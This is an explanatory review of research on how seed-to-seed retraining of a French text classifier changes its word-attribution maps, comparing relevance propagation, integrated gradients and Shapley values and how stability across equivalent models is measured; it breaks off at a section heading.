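# Whether more complex explanation methods make explanations of language models less dependent on training randomness

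## The question and the terms it needs

An attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. When the model sorts texts into categories, the parts are words, and people usually see the scores as a map of the text, with the words that contributed most shaded darkest. If someone retrains the model on the same texts and changes only the random numbers used in training, the new model can be as accurate as the old one and give a text the same label, but the map of that text can look different.

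Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, trained a classifier to separate news from opinion in articles from the website of RTBF, Belgium's French-language public broadcaster, and repeated the training many times with different random numbers. A passage from one news article describes a motion from the socialist opposition that makes a recognition conditional on negotiation and asks the government to act together with the European Union. The maps from two of the retrained models mainly highlight punctuation, the conjunctions *que* ("that") and *et* ("and"), and the first words of clauses. The map from a third model highlights the words for political actors, such as parties, the government and the European Union. All three models correctly classified the article as news. Someone who saw only one of the first two maps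 would probably conclude that the classifier had learned about form, while someone who saw only the third would probably conclude that it had learned about subject matter.

Bogaert and colleagues offer the three maps of one passage only as an illustration, alongside correlations they measured over many more models. In his doctoral thesis, *Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers*, Bogaert (2025) recounts that he found the phenomenon by accident. He had set out to detect machine-written news and turned to explanation methods because he could not tell which clues his classifiers used. While comparing two ways of adapting a language model to a task, he re-ran his experiments with different random numbers. Performance stayed about the same, but the list of most relevant words changed.

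### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the seed

The classifier in the example is CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model computes. The literature on this topic calls such models "large language models", though Bogaert notes that current ones can have about a thousand times as many parameters. CamemBERT's training has two stages. In the first, pre-training, software hides random words in 138 gigabytes of French text and adjusts the parameters until the model fills the blanks well. This gives the model a general representation of French that isn't tied to a particular task. Bogaert estimates that pre-training would take around 15 days on his group's server, which is why the organisation that releases a model normally does it once and everyone else starts from the result.

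Fine-tuning adapts the pre-trained model to a task. Bogaert and colleagues added a small component, called a classification head, to CamemBERT. The head turns the model's internal representation into two numbers, one for "news" and one for "opinion". They trained the whole model, including the head, on 8,000 labelled articles. The software takes a few articles at a time, computes how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Training on a corpus of this size takes about ten minutes.

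Chance enters fine-tuning at three points:

- The classification head is new, so its weights start at random values.
- The software shuffles the articles. Each adjustment starts from where the previous one ended, so another order sends the parameters along another path.
- At each step a technique called dropout switches off a random share of the network's units (10% here), so that the model does not come to depend too heavily on any of them.

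A single integer, called the seed, fixes all three. Instead of true randomness, computers usually use a formula that produces a long, random-looking sequence from the seed. Researchers usually publish the seed so that others can reproduce a training run. A run with a different seed may end with different parameters, because many parameter settings achieve a low error.

The experiments vary only the fine-tuning seed, and every retrained model starts from the same pre-trained CamemBERT. The differences between the three maps therefore come from a few minutes of fine-tuning. Pre-training also involves chance, but repeating it hundreds of times would cost far too much, so the evidence covers only part of the randomness in a finished model.

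The only way to find out whether a seed will produce a good model is to train a model with it. If models trained with different seeds perform equally well, there is no reason to prefer one of them. Bogaert and colleagues call models *equivalent* when they differ only in the seed and their accuracies do not differ significantly. They call a text *concordant* when all the equivalent models give it the same label. They compare explanations only on concordant texts, because models that disagree about the label should have different explanations.

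Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" when many models perform almost equally well on one task. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), a study of neural networks in general, compared different sources of chance in training and found that a larger set of good models does not necessarily go with lower agreement between their attribution maps. How much explanations vary therefore has to be measured separately from the size of the set.

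### Attribution, faithfulness, plausibility

A text x is a sequence of words x₁, …, xₙ. The model computes an output f(x) from the text, and an attribution assigns each word xᵢ a score R(xᵢ) for its contribution to f(x). Loncour (2025), in *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, gives the example of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. For "This movie was good", the word "good" should get a high score and the other three words should get scores near zero.

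Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produced the three French maps. It passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, to the words. LRP is deterministic, and so is a fine-tuned classifier in use, because dropout operates only during training. The same model and text always produce the same map, so any difference between two retrained models' maps of the same text comes from their training.

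A list of n scores is easy to read, but it cannot represent a property of the whole text, such as its length, or a relation between two distant words. It also cannot highlight a word's absence, even when that absence marks a category.

Attributions are usually judged by two criteria. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, and *plausibility* is how understandable and convincing people find it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, adds that a plausible explanation need not be correct. Loncour illustrates the contrast with a model that recognises cats in pictures. A printout of all its parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation that nobody could understand. A program that always printed "This animal has whiskers so it is a cat" would be perfectly understandable but unrelated to how the model works. A heat map over the picture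 falls between the two.

Plausibility is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) also makes this point, noting that an accurate account of a model may not match human intuition. A reader may find the map with the political actors more or less convincing than the maps with the commas, but that impression doesn't indicate which map describes its model correctly.

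All three could do so. As Loncour points out, two equivalent models may reach the same label in different ways, and then two different maps can both be faithful. But the maps might also differ because LRP distorts what the models do in a different way each time. Nobody can tell these cases apart from the maps alone. Whether a better explanation method would help depends heavily on which case is more common, because a more faithful method would still have to show any real difference between the models.

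*Stability* here means how well explanations agree across seeds, when the text stays fixed and the model changes. In the literature, the word often refers instead to agreement when the model stays fixed and the text changes slightly. For example, one might replace "said" with "stated" in a news report, see that the label remains the same, and check whether the map does too. Bogaert and colleagues treat sensitivity to the input and sensitivity to the model as separate criteria, and good behaviour on one does not guarantee good behaviour on the other. A method could give nearly identical maps for the two wordings under each model, but very different maps for the same wording under seeds 1 and 3.

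*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes choosing the best explanation method for a given model as independent of whether explanations stay stable across equivalent models. Most tests of attribution methods use a single trained model, so good results do not show how a method would perform after the model is retrained.

### The open question and why it matters

*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, March 2026) used LRP throughout and found that how unstable the explanations are depends on the texts, the categories and the task. Its conclusion ends by calling it "questionable" whether "more complex explanation methods" would make the explanations of such models depend less on the seed. "Questionable" tends to suggest doubt, but the sentence is part of a list of open questions, and the paper contains no experiment that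 supports either answer.

Bogaert and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that an explanation made of single-word scores might be too simple for a model that uses many kinds of features at once, and that this mismatch might make the explanation depend more on the seed. They presented this as a hypothesis and proposed testing it indirectly, by checking whether a simpler model with fewer parameters gives more stable explanations.

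Bogaert and colleagues use an imagined court to argue that the answer matters. In their example, an automated system passes judgment on someone, and equivalent versions of the system, trained with different random seeds, would support the same judgment with many different explanations. These explanations differ a great deal to a human reader, but no measure of the system's performance favours one over another. Giving the person all of them would hardly make the judgment comprehensible, and giving only one, even a convincing one, would be "at least partly arbitrary", since another seed would have produced a different one. They also consider a milder case, in which the explanations fall into a few groups that correspond to different reasonable interpretations of the law, but it would still be hard to choose one.

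A faithful explanation of the system the court used seems to be true of the judgment that system produced, whatever other systems might have done. That may be all that matters to someone looking for a fault in the deployed model. It is less useful to the person judged, who presumably wants to know what in the case called for the decision, not what one training run happened to settle on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. Greater faithfulness alone would therefore not remove the arbitrariness that troubles Bogaert and colleagues. That would require the explanations of equivalent models to agree, or people to see how they vary.

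Instability is not always harmful, and Bogaert and colleagues do not claim it is. They leave open whether it makes explanations less plausible, and note that human readers asked to justify the label "opinion" might also give varying reasons. They claim that anyone relying on a single map must first measure the variation. If every possible explanation were equally likely, choosing one would be completely arbitrary.

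### Two meanings of "more complex"

A "more complex explanation method" could be a different way of computing the same kind of map. Integrated gradients (IG) and Shapley values are the best-known candidates. IG adds up the output's gradient, or rate of change, along a path from an empty input to the real text. A word's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all orders in which the words could be added. Both methods usually need more computation than a single backward pass of LRP, but they produce the same form of output, one score per word.

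The phrase could also refer to a richer format. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, mention explanations with several relevance values for each word, or with values for combinations of words. In a film review that contains "not bad", a word-by-word map has to divide the credit between "not" and "bad", although neither word praises the film by itself. Interaction scores can add a value for the pair. However, a 50-word passage contains 1,225 pairs, and a reader cannot take in a table of that size as they would a coloured paragraph.

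Loncour and colleagues write only of "methods", but the earlier work suggests that they mean the format of the explanations at least as much. Under the 2023 hypothesis, the problem comes from explanations built from single words. In *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models*, Bogaert and Standaert (2024) likewise question whether explanations confined to single words, taken one at a time and summarised by averages, can be both simple and informative for such models. The last experimental chapter of Bogaert's thesis ends with a question about more complex "explanations or explanation methods", which covers both format and method.

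The thesis also describes how the format might matter. In a task where one key word decides the category, a model could rely on that word alone or on its combination with another word in the sentence, and models trained with different seeds could combine it with different words. Faithful word scores would then differ between seeds even though every model used the same key word. IG and Shapley values, like LRP, would still have to express the combination as separate scores for each word. Pair scores could show the combination directly, but if the second word changed with the seed, faithful pair scores would change too.

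So the two meanings require different experiments. Replacing LRP with IG or Shapley values tests whether LRP's way of calculating the scores causes the instability, but it keeps the single-word format. If the maps varied just as much after the replacement, the 2023 hypothesis about the format would remain unresolved.

Explanations written by a chatbot are richer still, but neither test suits them well. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues exclude them because the same model can justify the same answer in different ways, so including them would mix randomness from text generation with randomness from training.

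## How relevance propagation, integrated gradients and Shapley values score a word

LRP, IG and Shapley values all divide a model's output among the words of a text. They differ mainly in how they share credit when words have a joint effect, which a small example makes visible. Suppose a film-review classifier uses only two words. Let x₁ be 1 if the review contains "good" and 0 if it doesn't, let x₂ be the same for "very", and let the output be

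f = x₁ + x₁·x₂

"Good" alone gives an output of 1, "very" alone gives 0, and "very good" gives 2. One of the two points clearly belongs to "good". The other appears only when both words are present, and the formula does not determine how to divide it between them. As with "not bad", it has to be divided because each word gets a single score.

One score that is quick to compute is each input multiplied by the output's gradient with respect to it. The gradient is 1 + x₂ for "good" and x₁ for "very", so in "very good" the scores are 2 for "good" and 1 for "very". They add up to 3, although the output is 2, because both scores include the full product.

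Gradients can also miss an effect entirely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

A real language model represents each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) as a vector of several hundred numbers, called its embedding, rather than as a single 0 or 1. IG and most forms of LRP score each of those numbers, and people usually add the scores to get one score per token.

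### Relevance propagation as a set of constraints

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP for images. They assign a relevance to every unit in every layer of the network. The output unit's relevance is the output itself, and the relevances in each layer must have the same sum:

f(x) = … = Σ R⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σ R⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σ R⁽¹⁾

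This is the conservation rule, with layer 1 as the input and higher-numbered layers closer to the output. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies LRP to text using the same rule, and treats a positive score as evidence for a category and a negative score as evidence against it.

To get from one layer to the next, each unit k divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

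R(i ← k) = R(k) · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

In this formula, aᵢ is the activation (output) of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k. If two units contribute 3 and −1 to a unit whose relevance is 2, they receive shares of 3 and −1. A unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the units above it. When contributions nearly cancel, the shares can be much larger than the relevance being divided. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 to a unit whose relevance is 1 give shares of 30 and −29. To limit this, Bach and colleagues also give a version of the rule that adds a small number ε to the denominator.

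Conservation alone does not determine the scores. Bach and colleagues show that for a linear classifier, one could give every input a score with the same sign as the output and still conserve the total, even when some inputs count against the category. They define LRP by a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, and they accept that algorithms satisfying those constraints may give different results.

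Relevance propagation can score the example in several ways that all add up to the output of 2, because the proportional formula does not cover a product of two inputs. The output is a sum, so its relevance of 2 splits into 1 for x₁ and 1 for the product x₁·x₂. If the two words share the product's relevance equally, "good" scores 1.5 and "very" scores 0.5. If x₁ is treated as a fixed multiplier, all of the product's relevance goes to x₂ and both words score 1. If x₂ is the fixed multiplier, "good" scores 2 and "very" scores 0.

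Such products occur throughout transformers such as CamemBERT. In the attention layers, the model updates each token's vector with a weighted average of vectors called values. It computes both the weights and the values from the tokens in the text, so each term of the average is a product of two quantities that depend on the text. Anyone who adapts LRP to transformers has to decide how to divide each product's relevance between its two factors.

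### The version used in the retraining studies

Bogaert and colleagues used the version that Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) developed in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. It uses relevance propagation to score the attention weights in each layer, and then combines those scores into a map of the words by a different procedure:

1. The relevance starts at 1 for the category of interest and 0 for the others. It moves down through the linear layers by the proportional formula, but only along connections whose contribution is not negative.
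2. Wherever the network adds or multiplies two sets of activations, the method rescales the relevance that each set receives.
3. Each attention layer has several heads, which compute separate tables A of attention weights, with a row and a column for every token. The method multiplies the relevance R of each weight by the gradient ∇A of the output with respect to that weight. It drops the negative results, averages over the heads and adds the identity matrix I, which stands for the part of each token's vector that bypasses the layer: Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺.
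4. It multiplies the tables of all B layers together, starting with the one closest to the output: C = Ā⁽¹⁾ · Ā⁽²⁾ · … · Ā⁽ᴮ⁾.
5. It takes the row of C that belongs to the classification token, a marker whose final vector goes to the classification head. The entries in this row are the scores of the text's tokens.

The rescaling in step 2 deals with two problems. For a product, the basic rule gives the full relevance to each factor, so the scores in the example would be 2 and 1, which double counts in the same way as gradient times input. Rescaling halves each share of the product and brings the scores back to 1.5 and 0.5. For a sum, the shares still add up to the relevance being divided (conservation), but they can become very large. Chefer and colleagues consider the activations eᵃ and 1 − eᵃ, which add up to 1. With a = 10 and a relevance of 1, the shares would be about 22,026 and −22,025.

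The gradients in step 3 make the map specific to a category. In experiments by Chefer and colleagues, other versions of LRP gave almost the same map regardless of the category.

In a made-up example of steps 3 to 5, the text consists of "very good" and the classification token, and the model has two attention layers with one head each. In the upper layer, the classification token's row has 0.4 for "good" and 0.1 for "very". In the lower layer, the row for "good" has 0.5 for "very", and all other entries outside the diagonal are zero. Multiplying the two matrices gives "good" a score of 0.4 and "very" a score of 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. Two thirds of the score for "very" comes from its effect on the vector for "good". If the 0.5 had been −0.5, the method would have replaced it with zero, and "very" would have scored 0.1.

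These scores can't be negative, so the map cannot show that a word counted against the label. They also don't add up to the output, because steps 3 and 4 don't preserve the total. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that the procedure approximates an average of squared relevances rather than the additive contribution that LRP originally measured. CamemBERT splits some words into pieces, and Bogaert averages their scores to get one score for the word.

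Bogaert chose this version because earlier work had found it a good compromise between faithfulness and plausibility, and because it is deterministic. He contrasts it with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on random variations of the text and so can give different scores on each run. Requiring determinism would also rule out Shapley values estimated by sampling, but not integrated gradients.

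### AttnLRP and its successors

AttnLRP passes relevance all the way down to the tokens and keeps its sign. Achtibat and colleagues derive a rule for each operation in a transformer by approximating the operation with a linear function:

- Linear layers use the proportional formula with ε in the denominator.
- Functions that act on one number at a time pass their relevance on unchanged, and so does normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size.
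- Products of attention weights and values split their relevance equally between the two factors. Achtibat and colleagues prove that this equal split is also the Shapley value of a product when the baseline is zero.
- The softmax, which turns raw attention scores xᵢ into weights sᵢ that add up to 1, uses the rule Rᵢ = xᵢ(R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ), where R′ is the relevance that arrives from above.

The softmax rule deliberately lets some relevance disappear. Even if all N raw scores are zero, the softmax gives each token a weight of 1/N, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that no input should get credit for this constant part. Some earlier versions of LRP forced the softmax to conserve relevance. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on a passage about Mount Everest, the scores grew to around 10¹⁵ and the maps looked like random noise. They attribute one of these two rules to Chefer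 and colleagues, whose version of LRP they left out of their main comparison because it was numerically unstable in preliminary tests. They worked with language models far larger than CamemBERT, so it is unclear whether the same problem affects the French maps.

In 2022, Ali and colleagues avoided the softmax by treating attention weights as constants, so all the relevance flows through the values. In the two-word example, this corresponds to scores of 1 and 1 or 2 and 0, depending on which factor is treated as the attention weight.

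To compare faithfulness, Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens with a neutral value, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. A larger area means a more faithful explanation. On film reviews, using the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, AttnLRP scored 2.50, the method of Ali and colleagues 1.72, IG 1.23 and gradient times input 0.12. Achtibat and colleagues developed AttnLRP themselves and ran IG with only 20 steps, the low end of what its inventors recommend. The scores also come from a single trained model. Still, they show that two sets of LRP rules can differ as much from each other as LRP differs from IG.

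Work on the LRP rules continued in 2025. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early transformer versions applied the rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the other main component, the feed-forward blocks. *Revisiting LRP* adds relevance for the positions of tokens. *Always Keep Your Promises* attaches rules to the elementary operations that deep-learning software records as it runs a model, so users don't have to write a new version of LRP for each type of network. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* compares LRP with the simple test of removing one part of the input at a time and reports that the two can disagree.

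### Integrated gradients

IG starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of all the words, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. Along the way it averages the gradient, and it multiplies the average by the distance that each input has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the baseline is (0, 0) and the path runs through the points (α, α). The gradient for "good" is 1 + α, which averages 1.5 between α = 0 and α = 1. The gradient for "very" is α, which averages 0.5. The scores are 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to the output. In general, IG scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. IG also gives the correct score of 1 for the function that goes flat. From 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so it averages 0.5, which is then multiplied by the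 distance of 2.

Software cannot compute the integral exactly for a large network, so it averages the gradient at evenly spaced points. With 20 points, each at the end of a step, the example gives 1.525 and 0.525, which add up to 2.05. With 300 points, the sum is about 2.003. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model whose output changed very unevenly with the input.

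The baseline matters more than the number of steps. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to zero. They acknowledge that this is not a valid input, since no word has a zero embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero naturally represents a word with no importance. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other baselines, including the average input, samples from the training data and a paraphrase of the sentence. In the example, if each word appears in half of all reviews, the average input is (0.5, 0.5). IG then gives 0.875 to "good" and 0.375 to "very", so the share of "very" rises from 25% to 30%.

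The straight line is also a choice, and other paths can give different scores. Adding "good" first and then "very" gives each word 1, while the opposite order gives "good" 2 and "very" 0. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original claims that IG is unique. It gives four corrected sets of conditions, each of which only IG satisfies within a class of methods.

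### Shapley values

Instead of choosing one path, the Shapley value averages over every order in which the words could enter the text. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Let N be the set of all n words and let v(S) be the model's output when only the words in a subset S are present. The score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

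The first bracket is the proportion of all n! orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The second bracket is the change in output when word i is added to S. In the example, "good" adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its score is 1.5. "Very" adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its score is 0.5.

IG and Shapley values agree here because the joint effect is a plain product, but they can differ when it isn't. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. IG gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is smaller all along the straight line. Shapley values give each input half the credit because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective".

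Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which brought several attribution methods together under the name SHAP, shows that only the Shapley value satisfies three conditions at once: the scores add up to the output, an absent word gets zero, and a word's score does not fall when the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much to every subset. However, the scores are unique only after someone has chosen how to define v(S), the output when only the words in S are present, and a classifier has no built-in definition of that output for a partial text.

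Sarpong and Commey describe three common definitions of v(S). One replaces the absent words with a fixed baseline, as above. Another replaces them with words drawn from other texts. The third averages the output over all the texts that contain the words in S. These definitions give different results when words tend to occur together. Suppose half of all reviews contain both "very" and "good" and the other half contain neither. The average output is 1, and in a review with both words, the two words share the remaining 1 point. If absent words come from random other reviews, "good" scores 0.75 and "very" 0.25. If v(S) averages over the reviews that contain the words in S, each word scores 0.5, because a review with either word always has the other.

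The number of subsets doubles with each added word. A text of 20 words has about a million subsets. A text of 50 words has about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, and running the model on all of them would take over 35,000 years at a thousand runs per second. The news articles in Bogaert's second test corpus, from the newspaper *Le Soir*, average 480 tokens. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every model, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

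For long texts, people therefore estimate the Shapley values. They can draw random orders of the words and average each word's contribution over them, which takes about n runs of the model per order. Lundberg and Lee propose another method, Kernel SHAP, which draws random subsets of the words, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula with one coefficient per word to the outputs. In the fit, a subset of s words gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. If the fit uses these weights and every subset, the coefficients equal the Shapley values. In the example, the formula must give 0 for no words and 2 for both, so the coefficients add up to 2. The remaining outputs are 1 for "good" alone and 0 for "very" alone, and the best fit to them gives "good" a coefficient of 1.5 and "very" a coefficient of 0.5.

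Kernel SHAP needs fewer model runs than sampling orders does for similar accuracy, but its usual form assumes that words occur independently of one another. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also lists faster approximations for particular types of model, such as linear models and deep networks. Sampling makes the scores random. In the example, estimating the Shapley values from one random order would give either 1 and 1 or 2 and 0.

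### Cost, free choices and determinism

| Method | Work for a text of n words | Free choices | Same scores each time for the same model and text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP as in Chefer and colleagues | One run of the model, one backward pass for gradients and one for relevance | Rules for each type of layer, treatment of negative values, way of combining layers | Yes |
| AttnLRP | One run and about one backward pass | Rule for each operation | Yes |
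| IG | Usually 20 to 300 runs, each with a backward pass | Baseline, path, number of steps | Yes, if the baseline is fixed |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ runs with a fixed baseline | Meaning of "absent" | Yes |
| Sampled Shapley values | About n runs per order, or one per sampled subset | Meaning of "absent", number of samples | Only if the user also fixes the random draws |

A study of retraining has to explain every text under every model, so the amount of computation grows quickly. With 100 retrained models and 1,000 texts, LRP needs 100,000 explanations at a few passes each. IG with 100 steps needs 10 million gradient computations. Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples per text, the number that Achtibat and colleagues used for images, needs 200 million runs. Achtibat and colleagues did not run Kernel SHAP on large language models because of the computation required. CamemBERT is small enough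 to make the calculation feasible, but a researcher with limited computing resources would have to use fewer samples, texts or models.

The free choices affect the scores of every method in the table. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and ask researchers to report the ones they make. They also cite a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of what a map shows depends on the method, even when the model is not retrained. A test of stability therefore has to compare maps from the same method, with the same settings, across seeds.

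### Whether LRP is the simple method

Asking whether "more complex" methods would help assumes that LRP is fairly simple. It is simple in computing time, and its basic form is close to gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey note that the two coincide when a network has no constant terms and each unit outputs either zero or its input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the attention-aware version as the input multiplied by a modified gradient.

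LRP's complexity comes from its modifications. The version used for the retraining results has one rule for linear layers and another for sums and products. It also drops negative values twice, averages over heads, adds an identity matrix and multiplies the layers together. Researchers chose these steps by hand, and others have chosen differently. IG, by contrast, is one formula that applies to any network with gradients, and its users need only choose a baseline, a path and a number of steps. The Shapley value doesn't require access to the model's internals. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that LRP can score two networks differently even when they compute the same function.

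IG and Shapley values are more complex than LRP because they need more computation, but simpler because they have fewer rules. If maps from IG turned out to be more stable, the reason could be the averaging over many gradients or the absence of hand-set rules. Only the averaging would support the idea that complexity helps.

It is also uncertain how much of the instability observed so far comes from relevance propagation itself. The maps that Bogaert and colleagues compared combine propagated relevance with attention gradients, and Achtibat and colleagues report that Chefer and colleagues later obtained more faithful maps by leaving out the relevance and keeping the gradients. That finding concerned attention between two different sequences, which CamemBERT does not have. Still, changes in the CamemBERT maps from one seed to another could come from either the relevance or the gradients, and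 replacing the whole method with IG would not show which.

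## How stability across retrained models is measured

A few maps side by side can show that explanations change with the seed, but not how much they change, or whether they change more for one text than for another. Measuring this takes many models. The procedure that Loncour and colleagues used in 2026 has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the same pre-trained model 200 times on the same texts, with the same settings and a different seed each time.
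2. Keep a set of m equivalent models, usually 100.
3. Choose concordant test texts, which all m models label alike.
4. Explain each of these texts under each model with the same method.

For a text of n words, the result is a table with m rows, one per seed, and n columns, one per word. Each row is one model's map, and each column shows how one word's score varies with the seed. With LRP, the rows differ only because of training. A method that relies on random sampling would add estimation noise, which a comparison of methods would have to separate from the variation due to training.

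At the speeds Bogaert and colleagues report, fine-tuning 200 models takes roughly 27 hours on one graphics card, and explaining 1,000 texts takes another four minutes per model.

### Equivalent models

To decide whether a set of models is equivalent, Bogaert and colleagues compare the highest accuracy in the set, a, with the lowest, b. If t is the number of test texts and p is the average of a and b, they compute

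z = |a − b| / √( p(1 − p) / t )

and treat the difference as significant if z is above 1.96. The accuracies of all 200 models range from 93.1% to 96.6% on 1,000 test texts, which gives z = 5.0, so the full set is not equivalent. The 100 most accurate models range from 95.4% to 96.6%. Here p is 0.96, the denominator is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 1000) = 0.0062, and z = 0.012 / 0.0062 = 1.94. The set passes, but only just. If the weakest model had made one more mistake, z would have been 2.09.

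The published table gives a different impression. It lists a p-value for each set, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally accurate. The threshold of 1.96 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.025. For the full set and for the sets with the closest accuracies, the published values match the formula. For the sets of most accurate models, they do not:

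| Set | Lowest and highest accuracy | Published p-value | p-value from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 most accurate | 95.0%, 96.6% | 0.0860 | 0.0058 |
| 100 most accurate | 95.4%, 96.6% | 0.3227 | 0.0264 |
| 50 most accurate | 95.7%, 96.6% | 0.5616 | 0.0695 |

The last published value cannot be right, because the formula uses the absolute difference, so a one-sided p-value never exceeds 0.5. The calculation probably compared the lowest accuracy in the row with the highest accuracy in the corresponding "closest" set (95.9%, 95.7% and 95.6%) instead of with 96.6%, since this reproduces all three published values exactly. The French original, *Sensibilité des explications à l'aléa des grands modèles de langage* (2023), has the same numbers, so the translation did not introduce the error, and Bogaert repeats them in his thesis. The main conclusion still holds because the 100 most accurate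 models still pass. The 150 most accurate do not, although they appear to pass based on their published p-value.

The published formula is also too strict compared with the textbook test for two accuracies measured on separate samples of t texts. The textbook test uses 2p(1 − p)/t under the root, because both accuracies are uncertain. This divides z by √2, so the value for the 100 most accurate models falls from 1.94 to 1.37, and the 150 most accurate also pass, with 1.78.

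However, every model labels the same 1,000 texts, so the samples are not separate. Models that start from the same pre-trained parameters probably fail on many of the same difficult texts, and those shared mistakes do not show which model is better. McNemar's test, the usual test for such paired results, counts only the texts that exactly one of the two models gets right. The strongest and weakest of the 100 models make 34 and 46 mistakes. If they have 22 mistakes in common, the strongest alone is right on 24 texts and the weakest alone on 12, so z = (24 − 12) / √(24 + 12) = 2.0, which is significant. If they have only 10 in common, the counts are 36 and 24, and z = 1.55, which is not significant. The published accuracies do not include the overlap, so we cannot tell from them whether the set would pass a paired test.

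Models that pass any of these tests may still differ in accuracy by an amount that 1,000 texts are too few to detect. The same accuracies on 10,000 texts would give z = 6.1. Bogaert and colleagues acknowledge that their definition depends on the size of the test set, but say that one can always use more computation to train more models and select a narrower range.

The exact cut-off may not matter much for explanations. In one of the two texts that Bogaert and colleagues examined, the average correlation between two models' maps was 0.15 both for all 200 models and for the 100 most accurate. They were less strict in their later comparison with human readers, for which they trained 100 models, with seeds 0 to 99, and used all of them. If those models' accuracies were spread as widely as those of the earlier 200, the set would fail the z test.

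### Concordant texts

Models with similar accuracies can still make different mistakes, so the researchers also have to check the labels text by text. In the comparison with human readers, all 100 models gave the same label to eight of the ten newspaper excerpts. They split 96 to 4 on another and 43 to 57 on the last. For these two excerpts, Bogaert compared only the explanations from models that had chosen the correct label.

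Unanimity is harder to reach with more models. If each model independently had a 99% chance of giving a text its usual label, 100 models would all agree only 37% of the time. Concordant texts are therefore likely to be the easier ones, and results for them may not apply to borderline texts, which people might most want explained.

### Signal and noise

Bogaert and Standaert proposed the first numerical measures in 2024, borrowing the idea of a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) from information theory. Let R(s, w) be the score that the model with seed s gives to word w. Then

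- the signal S is the variance, across words, of each word's mean score over all seeds;
- the noise N is the variance of a word's score across seeds, averaged over all words;
- SNR = S / N.

The signal measures how much scores differ between words in the average map, and the noise measures how much each word's score varies from seed to seed. A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) below 1 means that the differences between words in the average map are smaller than the typical variation of a single word across seeds. Bogaert found ratios of about 0.25 for the example texts in his thesis.

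With few models, the SNR comes out too high because the mean scores still contain some chance variation, which differs from word to word and so counts as signal. If the seeds vary independently, this variation adds N/m to S and 1/m to the SNR with m models. Completely random explanations would then have an SNR of about 0.1 with ten models and 0.01 with 100.

### Correlation with the mean explanation

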